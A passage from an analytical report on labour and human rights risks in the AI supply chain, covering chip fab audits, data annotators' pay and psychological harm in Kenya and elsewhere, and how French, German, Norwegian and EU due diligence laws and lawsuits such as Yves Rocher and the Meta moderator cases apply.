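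Research suggests that audit results depend on who pays the auditor. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers in many industries and found that auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid. Factories that choose to pay might simply be better ones. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided this problem, although it concerned pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned some plants to auditors paid from a central fund, and those auditors were far less likely to report excessive pollution as legal.

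Audits have the blind spots that Human Rights Watch criticises, no matter who pays for them. Claeson (2024), in *Mandatory Human Rights Due Diligence*, explains that they mostly record what is visible on the shop floor or in the files, such as blocked exits and excessive hours. Workers who fear dismissal don't tell auditors they don't know about less visible problems, such as obstruction of unions. Claeson directs Electronics Watch, which offers a competing method, but the four failed attempts before Factory A support his point.

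The industry can point to cases where its system has led to remedies. Apple has reported that its suppliers have repaid more than $30 million in recruitment fees to over 37,000 workers since 2008. The Alliance took Electronics Watch's findings to Factory A in January 2025, and the factory accepted some of them and began planning improvements. Both examples show that buyers can get results once someone has found a problem, but they are weaker evidence that routine audits find problems.

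China's August 2026 ban on dealing with the Alliance applies to factories as well as refiners, so server and component makers there probably cannot keep commissioning its audits.

### What a buyer can do when it cannot leave

Nvidia knows which fabs make its chips, so it does not need to trace them. Its difficulty is that it depends on TSMC. Customers compete for TSMC's capacity, and one that makes awkward demands may fear losing its place in the queue.

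The EU directive defines "appropriate measures" as those that can effectively address the harm, are proportionate to its severity and likelihood, and are reasonably available to the company. Even a buyer without leverage can do several things that don't involve threatening to leave a supplier, though some lawyers might read "reasonably available" as excusing such a buyer. Under that reading, the directive would require least where suppliers are most powerful.

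The former TSMC doctor argues that more staff and later deadlines would solve the overtime problem. A customer whose delivery schedule causes the overtime contributes to the harm, and it can relax the schedule or pay for extra staff whatever its bargaining power. It can also ask for specific measures that cost a chip maker little, such as repaying workers' recruitment fees or giving subcontractors' technicians proper masks. Repaying a typical fee of $2,000 to $3,000 would cost an employer at most $1,000 a year per worker over a three-year contract.

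Large customers can also act together. TSMC's two biggest customers, generally thought to be Apple and Nvidia, provided about a third of its revenue in 2024. TSMC needs them too, so a joint request from its main customers would be hard to ignore.

Buyers also have more leverage where the evidence of recruitment debt is strongest. Packaging firms, component makers and server assemblers face real competition, so a buyer can credibly offer more business to those that charge workers no recruitment fees. Buyers have less leverage over wafer processors, but the most urgent need there is for health records that include subcontractors, and a customer can ask for those without threatening to withdraw business.

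If all this fails, the directive's last resort is for the buyer to suspend the business relationship. Omnibus I has softened that provision, and it is hard to imagine Nvidia suspending business with TSMC. In practice, buyers will be judged on whether they made serious and repeated efforts, and a yearly letter asking TSMC to follow the industry code should not be enough.

### How far each law reaches a fab

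Under the French vigilance law, the plan of a large company such as the telecoms group Orange must cover the server makers with which it has lasting contracts. The plan may also have to cover the fabs that make the servers' chips, depending on how "established commercial relationship" is interpreted, which is disputed. Chip makers fit the broad interpretation well, because chip designers often use the same fab for many years.

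The German Supply Chain Act applies most strictly to companies close to production. Infineon, a German chip maker, must check its own packaging plants in Malaysia every year, as well as TSMC, from which it buys wafers directly. TSMC is an indirect supplier to Microsoft, so Microsoft has to act only if it has substantiated knowledge of a possible violation there. The Korean agency's 2019 findings and the reports from Taiwan should provide that knowledge to buyers who know which factories they depend on. The Act lists debt bondage as an example of forced labour, so it covers recruitment debt well. Illness is harder to bring under the Act, because a health claim must involve a breach of local safety law, and the Korean agency could not say which substances had made people ill.

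Norway's Transparency Act covers chip factories without such a trigger. A company asked about recruitment fees charged to the workers who make a specific product could not respond with only a general statement that its suppliers follow the industry code.

From July 2029, the EU directive will cover every step from wafer to server. The general evidence on chemicals and recruitment debt should lead buyers to chip factories when they scope their supply chains for risks. The directive limits the questions buyers can put to smaller partners, but TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix are too big to benefit from that limit. Industry audits will be of limited help because the directive defines independent verification as the work of an expert free from conflicts of interest, and a buyer may struggle to show that an auditor chosen and paid by the factory meets that definition. If TSMC's own EU sales exceed the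 turnover threshold, the directive will also cover its fabs as its own operations, where no customer's leverage is needed.

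## Evidence from data annotation workers

Data annotators are often closer to the model developer in the supply chain than miners or chip workers are, with only one company in between. Researchers have documented low pay, short contracts and psychological harm among them, mostly in Kenya. But due diligence laws fit their work badly, because many annotators have no employer or fixed workplace and buyers can quickly move the work to another country.

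### Outsourcing firms and platforms

Developers employ some annotators themselves but buy most annotation from outsourcing firms and online platforms. Outsourcing firms have managers who supervise their staff, while platforms mostly use software to assign and check tasks. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), people work on platforms such as Appen and Clickworker as independent "work providers". In many countries that status leaves them without a minimum wage, sick pay or notice of dismissal.

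| Way of buying | Worker's status | Usual pay | Companies between worker and developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Employee | Salary | None |
| Outsourcing firm | Employee, often on a short contract | Monthly wage | One |
| Platform | Self-employed | Per task | One |
| Data vendor that uses a platform or subcontractor | Either | Either | Two or more |

Runyon (2025) explains in *Human Layer of AI* that every extra company in the supply chain takes a share of the fee. Keri Lloyd, a human rights consultant she interviewed, advises buyers to find out how many layers of subcontractors their supplier uses and which workers are employees.

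*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) found 17 large outsourcing firms operating in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mainly for North American and European clients. The study relied partly on the knowledge of members of the African Content Moderators Union because the industry is so secretive. Many of these firms sell both data annotation and content moderation, which involves removing abusive posts from social media. Evidence about moderators is therefore useful here, although they probably see more violent images than the average annotator.

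### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama to label text that described violence and sexual abuse. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* magazine in January 2023 that OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work and that the Kenyan labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama answered that the fee also covered buildings, benefits and the pay of team leaders. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for wages and counselling. Sama had ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

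The fee OpenAI paid its contractor was six to nine times the labellers' take-home wage, so a higher fee alone might not have raised wages. To ensure higher pay, OpenAI would have had to write a minimum wage for labellers into the contract and check their payslips.

### Pay

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 134 data workers in Kenya, conducted in December 2025. The most common pay band was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. About half the respondents worked 40 to 60 hours a week. That pay for those hours works out to between $0.77 and $1.73 an hour, which is no better than Sama's labellers earned four years earlier.

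The respondents volunteered through the messaging channel of a workers' collective, which probably attracts people with complaints. Kenya's official wage figures cover formal jobs, so comparing data workers' pay with the official average may also make data work look worse than the other jobs these workers could get.

Wilson and colleagues report that 79 respondents had worked "directly" for a large technology company, including 51 for OpenAI and 35 for Meta. Many probably worked on those companies' projects through an outsourcing firm, as Sama's labellers did. The answers still suggest that many annotators know, or think they know, who the client is.

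Pidoux and colleagues' questionnaire of 81 workers also found short contracts, wages below national averages and routine overwork across several companies and countries. The researchers designed it to support the union's organising, so it is better evidence of what organised workers complain about than of how common each problem is.

The evidence on platforms is more limited but similar. Fairwork, an Oxford research project that rates employers, surveyed more than 700 platform workers. None of the 15 platforms it assessed did better than the "bare minimum" on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, according to Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*. Workers in rich countries complain of low pay too. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* documents complaints from American data workers about low wages,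 unpaid training and time spent waiting for tasks.

Scale AI, a large American data vendor, disputes such criticism. In an AFP report published by Dawn, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), the company said it pays at least the local minimum wage. That may well be true, but workers could still earn too little to live on. After 2022 the lowest minimum wage in Nairobi was about 15,000 shillings a month, or roughly $115, well below the survey's most common pay band. Complaints about pay will therefore usually have to rely on the right to a living wage.

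### Psychological harm

In the Kenyan survey, 89 of the 134 respondents had some exposure to graphic content, and 60 of them saw it daily. They earned no more than the others, even after Wilson and colleagues accounted for hours and experience.

*Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), a report by the labour rights group Equidem, draws on interviews with 113 content moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. Brookings reports that 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya described 60 incidents of psychological harm, including depression, panic attacks and drug dependence. One worker could account for several incidents, and Equidem had no comparison group.

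The best clinical evidence comes from the Kenyan lawsuit against Meta. Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed 144 former Facebook moderators and found severe or extremely severe post-traumatic stress disorder in 81% of them. All were claimants who had volunteered for the assessment, so the rate among moderators in general is probably lower, but 81% is too high for self-selection alone to explain. The finding is weaker evidence about annotators who label text, and almost no evidence about those who draw boxes around cars.

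Scale AI told AFP that it warns workers about disturbing material, lets them stop a task at any time and offers an anonymous helpline. A right to stop protects workers only if they are not penalised for using it. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), Kenyan moderators said that their employers' software scored their speed and idle time, and that the scores affected bonuses, shifts and contract renewals. AlgorithmWatch found these moderators through encrypted chat groups and gives no sample size, but if an employer bases pay on such scores, a worker who skips the worst material loses money.

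### Contracts recovered through data requests

Five former moderators used European privacy law to find out what they had signed. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) helped three workers in Kenya write to Teleperformance, which has its headquarters in Paris, and two in Nigeria write to Sama, which has an office in the Netherlands.

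The five workers' data requests took from November 2024 to March 2025. Sama and Teleperformance both first replied that Kenyan law applied, then sent some of the data. Teleperformance sent one worker only its data retention policy, and later sent all three of its workers a link to payslips that none of them could download. Four of the five workers eventually received a contract or an appointment letter. The two Sama workers also received the confidentiality agreements they had signed, which they had never had copies of.

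Teleperformance hired two of the workers as customer service representatives, although both also moderated content. Their contracts required 45 to 48 hours a week and allowed supervisors to demand more. One paid 30,000 shillings a month (about $230, or less than $1.20 an hour) and the other 36,000. Sama paid 60,000 shillings, including an allowance. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20% for meeting targets that the contracts did not specify. Sama renewed one worker's contract for a single week. Its confidentiality agreements covered information about employees and lasted five years after the job ended, which could deter a former worker from talking to an investigator.

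The companies wrote these documents themselves, so they can hardly dispute the contract terms. But the five workers were moderators who had already spoken publicly about their jobs, and their cases cannot show how common such terms are. Tighanimine and colleagues present the study as a test of the method.

The legal basis for the method is also less settled than they suggest. They argue that the GDPR covers any organisation that moves personal data into or out of the EU. For a company with an EU office, the test under Article 3 is whether it handles the data in the context of that office's activities. This is easier to argue for a group run from Paris than for an American company with a Dutch office, and the two companies' partial replies do not settle the question.

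Sama has changed some of its terms under outside pressure. It met none of Fairwork's standards at first, then made 24 policy changes and scored 5 out of 10 in 2023. Its score fell to 3 in the next assessment.

### Workers as researchers

Some of the best access to workplaces comes from people who have worked in them. Data Workers' Inquiry supports 19 workers, in countries including Venezuela, Kenya, Syria and Germany, in investigating their own workplaces. Kenyan labellers have formed a Data Labelers Association. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes its campaign against low pay for work on AI training, moderation and sex chatbots.

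The Kenyan studies are not fully independent of one another. Mophat Okinyi, a former Sama labeller, co-authored the Kenyan survey, the map of African firms and the study of data requests. Researchers like him can reach workers whom confidentiality agreements keep from talking to strangers, but the studies' findings may agree partly because they draw on the same network. Equidem's interviews in Colombia and the Philippines, which found similar harm, are therefore especially useful.

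### Consultations in three regions

*Fragmented Responsibility* (2026) examines how outsourcing affects data workers. GIZ, Germany's state-owned development agency, commissioned the research from the Aapti Institute, an Indian research group, which interviewed 38 experts, including Okinyi, and held online consultations on Africa, Southeast Asia and South Asia. Participants in the consultations on all three regions described poverty wages, neglected mental health and intrusive monitoring by software.

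Participants from different regions wanted different remedies. African participants wanted continent-wide rules and already saw cross-border regulation as urgent. Southeast Asian participants wanted governments to include labour protection in their national AI strategies. South Asian participants prioritised legal recognition for platform workers, and foreign due diligence laws seemed secondary.

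GIZ found little awareness of the EU due diligence directive in all three regions. Local policymakers and labour organisers often did not know how it would be enforced or whether it applied to AI. Aapti had invited participants through its own networks and on experts' recommendations, so ordinary annotators probably know even less. The German Act and the EU directive both rely on complaints to reveal harm that a company's own checks have missed, but workers and unions cannot use a complaints procedure they do not know about.

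### Four reasons the laws fit badly

GIZ argues that lawmakers designed due diligence for factories and physical goods, and that its tools are poorly suited to remote digital work. This is partly right, but some of the obstacles come from auditors' habits and buyers' choices, and the statutes leave room to overcome them.

None of the four laws requires a site visit, so companies can use other checks for platform annotators, who may work at home where no auditor will visit. The German Act tells companies to agree on ways of checking that direct suppliers keep their promises, and lets the company choose the methods. A buyer can interview annotators by video, compare a sample of payslips with task records, and send a test complaint to the helpline. If the annotators work for an outsourcing firm, auditors can also visit its office.

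**Data workers may not legally be employees.** The EU directive's list of rights includes the self-employed, contrary to GIZ's claim that existing and proposed laws fail to account for them. Norway's law defines decent working conditions in terms of work, without requiring an employment contract. Under the German Act, however, the entry on pay may not cover the self-employed, and the local safety law on which the Act relies may also give them little protection.

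The EU's 2024 directive on platform work makes it easier for platform workers to prove that they are employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn it into national law. The directive applies only to work done in the EU, so it may help an annotator in Berlin but will not help one in Nairobi who does the same tasks.

Buyers and the public do not see task logs and piece rates. *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, a commentary for the Institute for Human Rights and Business, mentions labelling jobs that pay as little as $1.77 per task. Hourly pay cannot be worked out from that figure without knowing how long a task takes. A worker would earn $5.31 an hour if each task took 20 minutes, but about $0.89 an hour if each took two hours.

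Unpaid time can change the result just as much. Suppose an annotator completes 100 tasks at three cents each in two hours. The platform rejects 20 of them, and she spends another hour reading instructions and waiting for work. Her nominal rate is $1.50 an hour, but she receives $2.40 for three hours, or $0.80 an hour.

The platform usually holds nearly all the data for this calculation, which makes online piecework easier to audit than work in an artisanal mine. None of the four laws requires companies to publish such figures. GIZ recommends that lawmakers add this requirement, but buyers can already demand the figures by contract.

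Outsiders can request information from companies under Norway's law, but companies can often withhold commercial secrets such as piece rates. They cannot use secrecy to conceal actual harm to fundamental human rights that they know about.

Work can move to another country quickly. After moderators in Kenya sued Meta and its contractors, Meta moved its African moderation to Ghana, where the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reports that conditions are even worse than in Kenya. Kenyan courts have agreed to hear claims against Meta, so GIZ overstates the effect of the move when it says that more than 180 workers in Kenya were left without recourse. The timing suggests that Meta wanted to avoid the courts, but cheaper labour could also explain the move.

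Data Workers' Inquiry records that Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI, closed thousands of African accounts in March 2024. Tighanimine and colleagues describe Scale AI leaving Kenya and Nigeria without warning and without paying its workers.

Moving the work to another country does not end a buyer's legal duties, because due diligence laws bind the buyer wherever its suppliers are. Meta's moderators in Ghana worked for a subsidiary of Teleperformance, whose vigilance plan under French law must cover its staff in Accra as well as in Nairobi. The German Act requires a new risk analysis when a company should expect its risks to change significantly, which may well happen when it moves work to a new country.

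None of the four laws forbids a company to move work to cut costs. Moving work to punish workers for joining a union may violate their freedom to organise, which is on the German and EU lists of protected rights, but the motive would be hard to prove. Frequent moves also weaken the French law, which covers only lasting relationships with suppliers. After each move, investigators have to start again with new workers who may not yet have a union.

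### What developers publish about annotation

Johnston criticizes OpenAI's October 2023 supplier code for not defining who counts as a supplier or explaining how OpenAI checks compliance. An annotator could cite the code in a complaint, but an outsider cannot tell from it whether conditions have improved since OpenAI's contracts with Sama.

Johnston found no supplier code for Anthropic, but the company had addressed annotation in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a technical report from May 2025. It wrote that it hires workers through data platforms to compare answers and test the model for safety, and that it uses only platforms committed to fair pay and safe working practices. It also referred to wellness standards in its agreement with suppliers. The system card is more specific about annotation than a general supplier code, but it doesn't name the platforms, set a minimum pay rate or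 report the results of any checks.

Microsoft and Google publish yearly supplier reports. In its report for 2024, Microsoft compares its practice with the German and Norwegian laws and with the British, Australian and Canadian laws on modern slavery. Google cites the UN and OECD standards but does not match its policies to particular laws. Both reports deal mainly with hardware and other physical supplies, and Johnston warns that careful checks on hardware do not address the risks in data work. In 2022, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its own rules for buying annotation, which include paying workers above the local living wage.

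*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on AI teams, reports that several teams have tried new pay structures, offered mental health support and improved communication with annotators. The reviewed studies rely mostly on accounts from the companies' own staff, so they are better evidence that teams are trying new practices than that annotators are better off.

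Johnston expected OpenAI and Anthropic to do and publish more within a year or two. The EU has since postponed the directive's duties, so the directive does not yet require either company to publish anything about annotation.

### Three annotators under four laws

An annotator's protection depends mostly on which company sells the labels and which one buys them. The table compares three people who might label the same kind of text.

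| Annotator | France | Germany | Norway | EU (from July 2029) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleperformance employee in Nairobi | Covered as part of the group's own operations | Only through a client that the Act binds | Only through a client that the Act binds, unless it binds Teleperformance | Covered as part of the group's own operations |
| Employee of a small firm that labels for Microsoft | Only through Microsoft's French customers, on a disputed reading | Yearly check or substantiated knowledge, depending on who signs the contract | Covered by Microsoft's due diligence | Covered by Microsoft's due diligence |
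| Self-employed annotator on a platform that supplies OpenAI | Only through OpenAI's French customers, on a disputed reading | Only through OpenAI's German customers, after substantiated knowledge | Through customers that build OpenAI's model into what they sell | Through large customers, and through OpenAI if it passes the turnover test |

The French law gives the Teleperformance employee the strongest protection today because she works for the company that must publish the vigilance plan, not for one of its suppliers. Unions served Teleperformance with a formal notice under that law in 2019.

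In Germany, the result for the second annotator depends on how Microsoft organises its contracts. Its German staff work mainly for its German subsidiary. If the Act binds only that subsidiary, and the American parent signs the annotation contract, the labelling firm is only an indirect supplier and the subsidiary need not check it every year. Norway's law avoids this problem because it treats direct and indirect suppliers the same way.

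Self-employed annotators have the weakest position under every law now in force. OpenAI's customers can ask about annotators' pay but do not set it. If OpenAI meets the turnover threshold, the directive will place the due diligence duty on OpenAI, which negotiates the platform's fee and can write a minimum hourly rate into the contract.

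## What the courts have decided

Of the four due diligence laws, only the French one gives people a right to damages for harm caused by a company's poor due diligence. Courts have ruled on the merits of four cases under it, three of them since the start of 2025. The cases were about parcels, freight trains, cosmetics and oil. None involved a mine, a chip factory or an annotation firm, so a lawyer for a Congolese miner or a Kenyan labeller would have to argue by analogy.

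### Notice, injunction and damages

A case usually begins when a union, a campaign group or anyone else with an interest in the matter sends the company a formal notice explaining how its vigilance plan falls short. If the company does not comply within three months, the claimant can ask the Paris civil court for an injunction, and the court can add a penalty for each day of delay. According to Gibson Dunn (2026), this court has exclusive jurisdiction over these cases. The claimant does not have to show that anyone has been harmed, because a plan that leaves out a serious risk already breaks the law.

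A separate article, which appears in the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement du 12 mars 2026 dans l'affaire dite « Yves Rocher »* (2026), covers damages. It requires a company to compensate for any harm that it could have avoided by carrying out its vigilance duties. The claimant must prove a fault in the company's vigilance, a personal harm, and a causal link between them. France's Constitutional Council, which reviewed the law in March 2017, held that the link must be direct and that the company is liable only for its own failings. A miner who proves that a mine broke the law must therefore still prove that the company whose batteries contain its cobalt was at fault, and that this fault directly caused the harm.

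Parliament had also included a fine of up to €10 million, or €30 million if the failure had caused damage. The Constitutional Council struck it down because phrases such as "reasonable vigilance measures" were too vague to justify a penalty. The law still has no fine and no supervising authority, so its enforcement depends on who is willing to sue.

### Sixteen lawsuits

*French Duty of Vigilance* (2026), a tracker by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, lists 16 lawsuits up to 19 March 2026. The table shows the nine that have led to a significant ruling or a settlement, and includes a judgment from June 2026.

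| Company and subject | Filed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TotalEnergies, oil project in Uganda and Tanzania | October 2019 | Inadmissible, February 2023 |
| TotalEnergies, climate | 2020 | Inadmissible, July 2023; reopened on appeal, June 2024; claimants partly won, June 2026; TotalEnergies has appealed |
| EDF, wind farm in Mexico | October 2020 | Inadmissible, November 2021; reopened on appeal, June 2024; open |
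| Suez, contaminated water in Chile | July 2021 | Inadmissible, 2023; upheld on appeal, June 2024 |
| La Poste, subcontracted labour | December 2021 | Claimant partly won, December 2023; upheld on appeal, June 2025 |
| Yves Rocher, dismissals in Turkey | March 2022 | Damages, March 2026; open to appeal |
| Idemia, biometric technology in Kenya | July 2022 | Settled, July 2023 |
| TotalEnergies, damages for Ugandan residents | June 2023 | Open; order to disclose documents, September 2025 |
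| SNCF, closure of its freight subsidiary | February 2024 | Claimants lost, February 2025 |

Courts dismissed four cases on procedural grounds, but appeal judges reopened two of them, leaving two dismissed. Courts have ruled on the merits in four cases, and another was settled. The other nine were still open in March 2026, although Danone and its opponents had agreed to mediation in 2023.

New suits have become rarer. The tracker lists five for 2023, one for 2024 and two for 2025. In De Gaulle Fleurance's *Duty of vigilance* (2026), a lawyer at another firm, who counts none for 2024, attributes the decline to the failure of early claims and to companies taking the law more seriously. The first explanation is better documented.

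In the first Uganda case, six campaign groups asked for urgent measures against TotalEnergies over an oil field and a pipeline. The parties spent two years arguing over which court should hear the case. In February 2023 the judge found the claim "inadmissible" (Africanews, 2023) because the demands had changed too much since the formal notice of 2019. This rule was hard on claimants, because a group that keeps investigating while it waits for a hearing will naturally refine its demands.

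The Paris Court of Appeal relaxed the notice requirement on 18 June 2024 in the EDF and TotalEnergies climate cases. It accepted that a lawsuit may target a later year's plan than the notice did, as long as the complaint is the same in substance. It rejected the Suez claim because the campaigners had sued the wrong company in the corporate group, a mistake that claimants in Santiago or Nairobi could easily make.

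La Poste, the French post office, lost the first judgment on the merits. The union SUD PTT had complained about undocumented workers sorting parcels, supplied by a subcontractor's agency. The court ordered La Poste to draw up a proper risk map, assess its subcontractors against it, set up an alert system after consulting the unions, and publish a way of monitoring its measures. The appeal court upheld this in June 2025. The ruling matters for data annotation because it concerned a subcontractor's temporary staff, and because the court did not accept a general description of risks as a risk map.

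In the SNCF case, unions argued that the railway company had ignored the job losses and extra lorry traffic that would follow the break-up of its freight business. The court dismissed the claim because the unions' evidence was not concrete enough to require a change to the company's risk map.

In the climate case, the court held on 25 June 2026 that TotalEnergies' plan must include emissions from the fuel its customers burn, and gave the company six months to complete it. But a judge may not set a company's targets or replace the measures it chose with detailed ones, according to the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (2026). The court will check the new measures after a hearing on 21 January 2027. TotalEnergies announced its appeal in July, but the order applies in the meantime, according to Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026).

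By the same reasoning, a union could get a court to order an outsourcing group to add trauma among annotators to its risk map, along with suitable measures, but not to pay a particular wage or provide a fixed number of counselling sessions.

### Yves Rocher and the proof of causation

The Yves Rocher judgment of March 2026 is the first to make a French parent company pay for harm at a foreign subsidiary under this law. The cosmetics group had bought 51% of a Turkish manufacturer in 2012. In 2018 the union Petrol-Is recruited 157 of the 379 workers at the manufacturer's factory, and the subsidiary dismissed more than 130 union members.

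The company argued that Turkish law applied and that its two-year time limit had expired. Under the EU's Rome II regulation, a court normally applies the law of the country where the harm occurred, but a state can treat a rule as so important that its courts apply it regardless. In the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement rendu le 12 Mars 2026* (2026), the judges placed the French vigilance law in that category, relying on the parliamentary debates and the Rana Plaza disaster that prompted it. They also ruled that the five-year French time limit started only in June 2020, when the company published the plans and outsiders could see what was missing.

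Most of the 81 workers received nothing. The court found that 72 of them could no longer sue because they had accepted a settlement from the subsidiary, even though the parent had not signed it. One of the remaining nine had already won compensation in Turkey and could not show a separate loss, and two had sent the court only their identity cards. The other six described threats and pressure to leave the union, and a Turkish labour inspection and the company's own audit supported their accounts.

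The fault was easy to prove because the plans for 2017 and 2018 assessed suppliers but left out the group's own subsidiaries. To decide causation, the judges considered what the company had known and what it could have done. Consultants who examined the Turkish business before the purchase had warned that Turkish employers tried to keep unions out, and had named Petrol-Is. In emails from April 2018, managers worried that labour costs might rise by 40%. The company had also boasted of the action plan it put in place in June 2018, and so had admitted that it had the power to step in. The court concluded that taking the risk into account would have prevented the dismissals.

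This reasoning is persuasive for the workers dismissed in 2019, after the parent had audited the factory, but weaker for the one dismissed on 23 March 2018, before the emails and before the company had presented its first plan to shareholders. The court did not consider his case separately. It also did not address the company's argument that the workers had lost, at most, a chance of avoiding dismissal. Accepting that argument would have reduced the awards.

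Each of the six received €8,000, although the court's press release gives €8,000 as the total for all of them. The women had asked for €70,000 each and the men for €45,000 each. With €40,000 for the union, the company owed about €88,000 before legal costs, a small sum for a multinational. A company facing thousands of claimants without a settlement could owe much more.

### The notice to Teleperformance

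The French law has come closest to outsourced digital work with the formal notice that the campaign group Sherpa and UNI Global Union, a federation of service workers' unions, sent to Teleperformance in July 2019. According to UNI Global Union's *France* (2019), the company left the plan the law requires out of its 2018 annual report, then published a two-page plan without involving unions or looking for specific risks to workers. Teleperformance replied that it had published a plan in December 2018 and would publish a fuller one in September.

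In April 2020, UNI and four French unions complained to the French National Contact Point about the company's handling of Covid-19 and its treatment of unions in several countries. The contact point handles disputes under the OECD's guidelines and cannot issue binding orders. In 2021 it found that the Covid measures broadly met the guidelines, and it recommended that the company do more to respect workers' right to organise. The unions did not go to court, and the Simmons & Simmons tracker lists no suit against the company.

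Press coverage did more than legal action to bring about an agreement between Teleperformance and UNI Global Union. In November 2022 *Time* magazine and a Colombian organisation published accounts of the conditions in which Teleperformance's staff moderated TikTok videos in Colombia, and the country's labour ministry announced an inquiry. Within weeks the company was negotiating with UNI, according to the French contact point's closing statement, *Circonstance spécifique « Teleperformance en France et dans le monde»* (PCN français, 2022). On 1 December they signed an agreement that UNI Global Union (2022) described as covering 440,000 employees, with commitments on union rights, health and content moderation.

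In return, Nearshore Americas reported, the agreement required UNI to give the company a reasonable time to settle a labour dispute before taking legal action, and to remove negative news about the company from its own website. These terms made a vigilance suit by UNI less likely, though they did not bind Sherpa or individual workers. The three-year agreement has since expired. In July 2026 a group of American public officials and shareholders wrote in the NYC Comptroller's *Letter to Teleperformance from Financial Officers* (2026) that the agreement's renewal was still unresolved, largely because of a dispute over whether it should cover staff in the United States.

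The threat of a lawsuit probably helped to produce a longer vigilance plan. It is hard to attribute the agreement to that threat, because the agreement came more than three years later and three weeks after the Colombian inquiry. No judge examined the plan, so nobody knows whether two pages would have been enough in 2019, but a similar document would be unlikely to satisfy a court after the La Poste ruling.

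### American and Congolese claims over minerals

In December 2019 Congolese families sued Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Dell and Tesla in Washington over children killed or injured while digging for cobalt. They sued under an American anti-trafficking law that lets victims sue anyone who knowingly profits from "participation in a venture" that the defendant knew, or should have known, used forced labour. The case, *Doe v. Apple*, tested whether buying cobalt makes a company part of such a venture.

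The trial court dismissed the claim in 2021, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2024. The appeals court accepted that the families had suffered an injury for which they could seek damages. But it held that a venture requires some shared undertaking, and that buying cobalt through a global supply chain does not create one between a company and the people running a mine, even if the company knows about child labour in general.

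The same reasoning might hurt annotators less, because a developer that hires an outsourcing firm, sets its targets and checks its output has a much closer relationship with that firm than Apple has with a mine. Annotators would have difficulty proving forced labour, the other half of the test, because low pay and disturbing material do not in themselves amount to it.

In December 2024, lawyers for the Congolese government filed criminal complaints in France and Belgium against local subsidiaries of Apple, accusing them among other things of handling minerals looted from eastern Congo and misleading customers about their supply chain. Apple denied the accusations. French prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence, while a Belgian investigating judge was still examining the complaint there in late 2025. Criminal investigators can seize documents that a civil claimant would never see,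 but the complaints still depend on linking particular metal to particular products. A complaint based on a vigilance plan was not an option because Apple is a foreign group with too few staff in France to be covered by the vigilance law.

In November 2025 the organisation behind *Doe v. Apple* sued Apple again in Washington, this time under a consumer protection law. The organisation claims Apple misleads buyers about its minerals and asks the court to stop this. This kind of claim does not require proof of who dug the ore, but it cannot win compensation for miners.

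### The Kenyan cases against Meta

Claimants in Kenya have got further by arguing that the client is, in effect, their employer. Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022 over working conditions and his dismissal after he tried to organise colleagues. In March 2023 a larger group, eventually more than 180 moderators, sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, the firm due to take over the work. They claimed that Sama had made them redundant unlawfully and that Majorel had refused to hire them.

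Meta argued that it had no office or employees in Kenya and that the court had no jurisdiction over it. Employment court judges disagreed with Meta in both cases. In an interim ruling in June 2023, one judge found that Meta appeared to be the moderators' real employer, because they did Meta's work on Meta's systems and to Meta's standards. Settlement talks failed that autumn, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals and let both cases go to trial. Neither case had reached a judgment on the merits by mid-2025.

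The interim finding is the most useful ruling so far for annotators who know their client, because it is based on who controlled the work, not on the wording of the contract. It is provisional, and a judge could decide otherwise after hearing the full evidence. An annotator who labelled images for several clients through a platform would find it harder to identify one real employer.

A bill introduced in Kenya's Senate in 2024, the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, would make the outsourcing firm alone responsible for claims by its staff, who could no longer sue the client. President William Ruto told a business audience that December that the law was changing so that nobody could take outsourcing companies to court in the same way again. The Business Laws (Amendment) Act he signed that month is a separate law, mostly about banking and other regulation. The Senate bill was still before parliament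 in mid-2025, and it is unclear whether it has passed since. Even if it has, it would not normally end claims that workers had already brought.

### Liability after Omnibus I

The 2024 text of the EU due diligence directive would have given victims a right to damages in every member state. A company would have been liable if its deliberate or negligent failure to prevent or end a harm caused someone damage, but not if only its business partners had caused the damage. States would also have had to let unions and campaign groups sue on victims' behalf, and to apply their own liability rules even where foreign law would otherwise govern the case.

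Omnibus I deleted all three provisions, but the directive still regulates how claims under national law proceed. According to Noerr, it keeps the rules on time limits and evidence, so courts must be able to order a company to hand over documents it controls. Noerr adds that a review clause allows the EU to reconsider common liability rules.

Each EU state can decide its own rules on civil liability. The Paris court said so in the Yves Rocher judgment, though it still called the change to the directive a proposal two weeks after the EU had published the final text. In the TotalEnergies judgment, the court noted again that states may have stricter rules of their own. The directive's ban on diverging national duties does not cover civil liability, so France can keep or drop its damages article.

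Breaching Germany's Supply Chain Act does not in itself make a company liable for damages, but a victim can still sue under ordinary negligence law, and a union or campaign group can bring the case on the victim's behalf. Norway's Transparency Act does not provide for damages either.

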